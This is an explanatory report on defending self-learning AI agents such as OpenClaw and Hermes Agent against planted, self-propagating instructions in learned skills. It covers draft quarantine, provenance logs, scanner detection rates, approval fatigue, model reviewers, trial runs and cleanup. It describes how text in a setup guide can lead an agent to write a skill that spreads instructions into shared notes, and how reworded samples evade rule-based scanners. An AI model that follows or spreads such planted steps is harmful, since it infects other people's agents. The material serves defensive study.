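| Keep earlier versions | Latest 10 per skill | The files that each logged change affected |

### Holding the draft

A quarantined skill is stored where no agent will load it until somebody has checked it. OpenClaw offers this in its "propose" mode, where a background review saves its result as a draft that never loads as a skill. The planted step could then be saved but not reloaded, even if the model had accepted it as legitimate.

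OpenClaw's version has gaps because only background reviews produce drafts. If the owner directly asks the agent to learn from the setup guide, the skill goes live at once. Hermes Agent's approval setting covers both cases, and Nous Research provides a matching setting for memory notes.

OpenClaw also lets the owner review drafts in chat. The agent reads every waiting draft, recommends which to keep and asks before saving anything. This is convenient, but it means that a model with tools reads any planted text, which quarantine should prevent. The owner can avoid this by reading the drafts in OpenClaw's control panel instead.

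OpenClaw holds up to 50 drafts per agent. Once the list is full, background reviews save nothing more. If the owner never looks at the drafts, the agent eventually stops learning in the background, which is safer than using unchecked skills.

An upgrade can change how skills are reviewed. According to an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, version 2026.10.4 let the agent approve its own proposals by default, so an owner who wanted to check every skill had to change two settings. The next release dropped the approval step, and its upgrade tool turned off background learning for owners who had relied on that step. This was cautious, but an owner who noticed only that the agent had stopped learning might have turned learning back on without realising that the approval step was gone.

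### Recording where the skill came from

The odd last step is easier to judge once the owner knows where it came from. Hermes Agent's log shows whether the owner, the agent or a background process made each change, and in which session, if available. It also stores a hash (a short code that changes if the file's contents do) of each file before and after the change. For skills from a marketplace or website, Hermes Agent also records the source address.

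If the agent wrote the skill itself, the owner can use the log to trace it to Monday's session but not to the setup guide. The owner would have to reread the conversation to find the source, and might not find it if they had deleted the conversation.

Nous Research warns that the "created_by" field in Hermes Agent does not prove who wrote a skill and only controls whether automatic maintenance may manage it. A trusted publisher's name is also weak evidence of what a skill now contains, because the background review can edit any skill, including those the owner wrote or installed.

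The software company Red Hat (2026) advises owners to restrict who can change skill files. It considers the risk fairly low because an attacker would first need access to the computer's files. That reasoning is weaker for an agent that edits its own skills, since the agent already has access and the attacker only has to get it to make the change.

### What automatic scanners catch

In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Public marketplaces use four of the six. Some scanners apply fixed rules, such as a search for code that reads passwords, while others have a language model read the skill.

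| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | Rules | 7% | 0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules | 36% | 12% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 95% | 18% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Rules | 52% | 17% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 94% | 22% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 8% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 85% | 50% |
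| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93% | 6% |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 95% | 31% |

Rules did worst when the attack was in plain English. In one collection of plain-English skills, Cisco's rules caught 7.5 per cent of the malicious ones, and adding Qwen3.6 raised this to 96.8 per cent. A self-propagating instruction needs no code, so an owner should not rely on rules alone to find one. Zhang and colleagues found the same limit in Hermes Agent's scanner, whose more than 65 rules blocked every original AgentWorm sample but let the reworded ones through.

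In about 75 per cent of the cases where the scanners that used a model missed a malicious skill, the scanner had found the problem but rated it as minor or dismissed it. An owner who reads the individual findings, and not just the verdict, could therefore catch some of the malicious skills that the scanner lets through.

More than a third of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to passwords, settings or other local data, much as in the scan of scientific skills. Another 10 per cent concerned text that sounded like an attempt to give the agent orders. Because a skill consists of instructions, a scanner has to determine whether an order serves the skill's purpose, which is much harder than detecting the order.

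The best of these error rates are tolerable for a single owner. If an agent drafted ten harmless skills a week, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 would block one about every eleven days, and each scan would cost about a tenth of a cent. A more expensive model can do worse. With GPT-5.4, the same scanner cost about 50 cents per skill and blocked nearly five times as many harmless ones.

Results also depend heavily on the test. SkillFortify, another scanner, caught 92.6 per cent of malicious skills and raised no false alarms in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), which used the scanner's own benchmark. On skills from unfamiliar sources in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), it caught 25.3 per cent of the malicious ones and flagged about half of the harmless ones. The earlier paper warned of part of this problem, noting that its harmless skills came from a generator and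 that real ones would be a harder test.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) reports the usual trade-off between detection and false alarms on a larger set of skills. Sentry's scanner caught 98.4 per cent of malicious skills but flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless ones, while VirusTotal flagged only four harmless skills but caught 21.6 per cent of the malicious ones. Adding a model to a scanner does not always help. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Cisco's scanner caught fewer malicious skills and raised more false alarms after the researchers added a small model with eight billion parameters.

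Yang and colleagues' figures probably overstate how well the scanners would check an agent's own drafts. The researchers left out skills whose intent they could not determine, which are the hardest to judge, and they used skills that people had published or built for testing. Ying and colleagues' model judge missed most of the harmful skills that SkillX had distilled from past work. The last step of the website skill could easily pass review, because nothing in it looks like theft or damage.

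### Approval fatigue

A person might still catch the step, but only if they read that far. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The OpenClaw owner who gave up on approvals had been spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on them, which would come to about 120 to 180 hours a year.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but did not make clear what it would do to the user's files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect tiredness rather than growing trust.

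Reviewers of finished code show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the latest tenth, and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they cannot rule out that the agents' code improved. Better code would also attract fewer comments, so the study at most suggests that habit is the cause.

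*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a more direct test, because the researchers knew which request was dangerous. While 1,053 paid testers worked with Anthropic's programming agent, the researchers replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

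### Using a second model as the reviewer

A separate model that checks commands blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous requests, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. People caught only six commands that the model had allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. But Anthropic was testing its own product, the testers had no projects of their own to protect, and the commands were obviously dangerous to anyone who read them.

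The model did much worse on harder cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of an earlier version on 128 ambiguous scenarios. The system missed 81 per cent of the risky actions, partly because some changes made through file edits never reached the reviewing model. The website skill is more like these cases than Anthropic's, because copying a procedure into shared notes is not clearly dangerous and the agent would do it by editing a file. A reviewing model could stop this only if it checked file edits.

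The reviewing model also has to read the planted text, which might influence it too. OpenClaw's announcement *Safer Than YOLO* describes an optional command reviewer designed to limit the damage. The reviewing model treats everything in a command as untrusted, and if the text tries to sway the decision, the software refers the command to a person. The model can approve only one low-risk run at a time, so a mistaken approval does not become permanent. For commands on connected machines, approval also covers only the exact command requested, and the software rejects any version changed afterwards. The announcement gives no error rates.

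Approval of a skill also needs to be tied to its exact text. Otherwise the owner could approve a harmless draft and the agent could change it before saving. OpenClaw's former proposal system had a version of this. A proposed update expired if the live skill had changed in the meantime, and the software scanned the proposal again just before making it live.

### What a reviewer needs to see

People seem to read a plan more critically than a single command. According to Anthropic, users of its programming agent reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. They may reject plans over matters of taste, but they are still reading them. A skill is more like a plan than a command, and one review can cover hundreds of later uses, so an owner has good reason to spend a few minutes reading it.

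The reviewer needs to see the whole change. Hermes Agent can show a full comparison of the old and new versions, but it shortens long comparisons in messaging apps. The planted step comes at the end of the website skill, so an owner who approves the change in one of these apps might never see that step.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people can look at a permission request without understanding it. A useful display would therefore show the text and explain that, in the last step, the agent will write instructions into a folder that other people's agents read. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether an action is reversible. Adding a line to shared notes is only partly reversible, because the owner can delete it from the notes but not from the memory of every agent that has already read it.

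The reviewer also needs to know which web pages, documents and messages the agent read before it wrote the skill. OpenClaw shows a reason with each draft, but the agent writes that reason, and text planted in those sources could influence it. The skill's title and description can mislead in the same way. Ying and colleagues' judge caught more harmful skills when it could not see the title and description, so a reviewer may do better to read the steps first.

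A model reviewer may also catch more if it judges selected passages instead of whole skills. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), a model that read whole skills caught 81 of 131 malicious ones, while a method that first picked out passages for the model to judge caught 109. The 131 include only skills that at least one of the two methods caught, so any that both missed are left out.

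When checking for self-propagating instructions, it is most useful to highlight steps in which the agent reproduces the skill, recommends it to others or changes a startup file. Some legitimate skills include such steps, for example to preserve a licence notice, so the software should ask the owner about them rather than reject them automatically. The owner can then remove the step and keep the rest of the skill. OpenClaw's June 2026 design suited this well because the owner could ask the agent to revise a draft before accepting it.

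### Trying the skill on one agent first

An approved skill can stay with one agent before others get it. OpenClaw keeps a learned skill with the agent that wrote it unless the owner copies it to a shared location. Hermes Agent also saves new skills locally by default, but an owner can have it write them directly to a folder that a group of agents shares. Sharing immediately saves time when the skill is good, but it removes the chance to find a problem while only one agent has it.

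A trial can reveal a harmful step only if that step runs during the trial. If the website skill copied itself in one task out of 20, a trial of ten tasks would miss the behaviour about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The trial agent should have no access to shared folders or outgoing messages, or the trial itself could start spreading the skill. The owner can look for attempts by the agent to use these channels.

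Approval should lapse when the skill changes. Hermes Agent applies this idea to skills that come with a software project. The owner decides once whether to trust the project, but Hermes scans each skill again whenever its contents change and refuses to load any it rates as dangerous. This prevents a publisher from getting a harmless skill approved and adding the harmful part later, provided that the scanner recognises it.

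### Withdrawing the skill

Suppose nobody noticed the last step, and the procedure is now in the team's shared notes. Deleting Monday's conversation would not remove the procedure, because it is saved as a skill in a separate file. Wiping the OpenClaw agent's workspace would not remove it either, because OpenClaw keeps learned skills elsewhere. The owner also has to check all the other places where Zha and Wang say an instruction can survive, including memory notes, scheduled tasks, scripts, cached summaries and shared message logs.

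Version history makes the skill itself easy to repair. OpenClaw's undo function reverses every skill change that one background review made, and the owner can also restore a single skill. Hermes Agent can reverse one logged change without touching other skills, and can restore a skill that the agent deleted. These functions apply only to skills, so they would not remove a line that the agent had also saved to its memory or written in the shared notes.

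OpenClaw's history keeps only ten versions of each skill, so if the agent edits the website skill every day, the last clean version disappears in less than two weeks. Restoring an old version also discards any useful corrections made since then. Hermes Agent's log can miss changes because the software lets a change go ahead even when it fails to record it. The two companies' guides explain how to undo changes but report no tests of how completely this removes an infection.

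Finding the other copies is harder, because a search by hash finds only exact matches and would miss a copy that another agent had reworded or merged into its own skill. If the skill came from a publisher, a corrected version might not reach every agent either. By default, Hermes Agent's update command skips any skill that has changed since installation, including one that the agent's background review has edited. This protects the owner's improvements, but an agent that has altered an infected skill would keep it unless the owner forced the update.

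The team also has to withdraw the copies together, because any that remain could reinfect the clean agents. The safest way is to pause all the agents, including their scheduled runs, then clean the shared notes and each agent's files before restarting any of them. The hosting company's guide may still contain the planted line, so the owners should also block that page or turn on approval for new skills. Otherwise the next agent that reads the guide could write the same skill.
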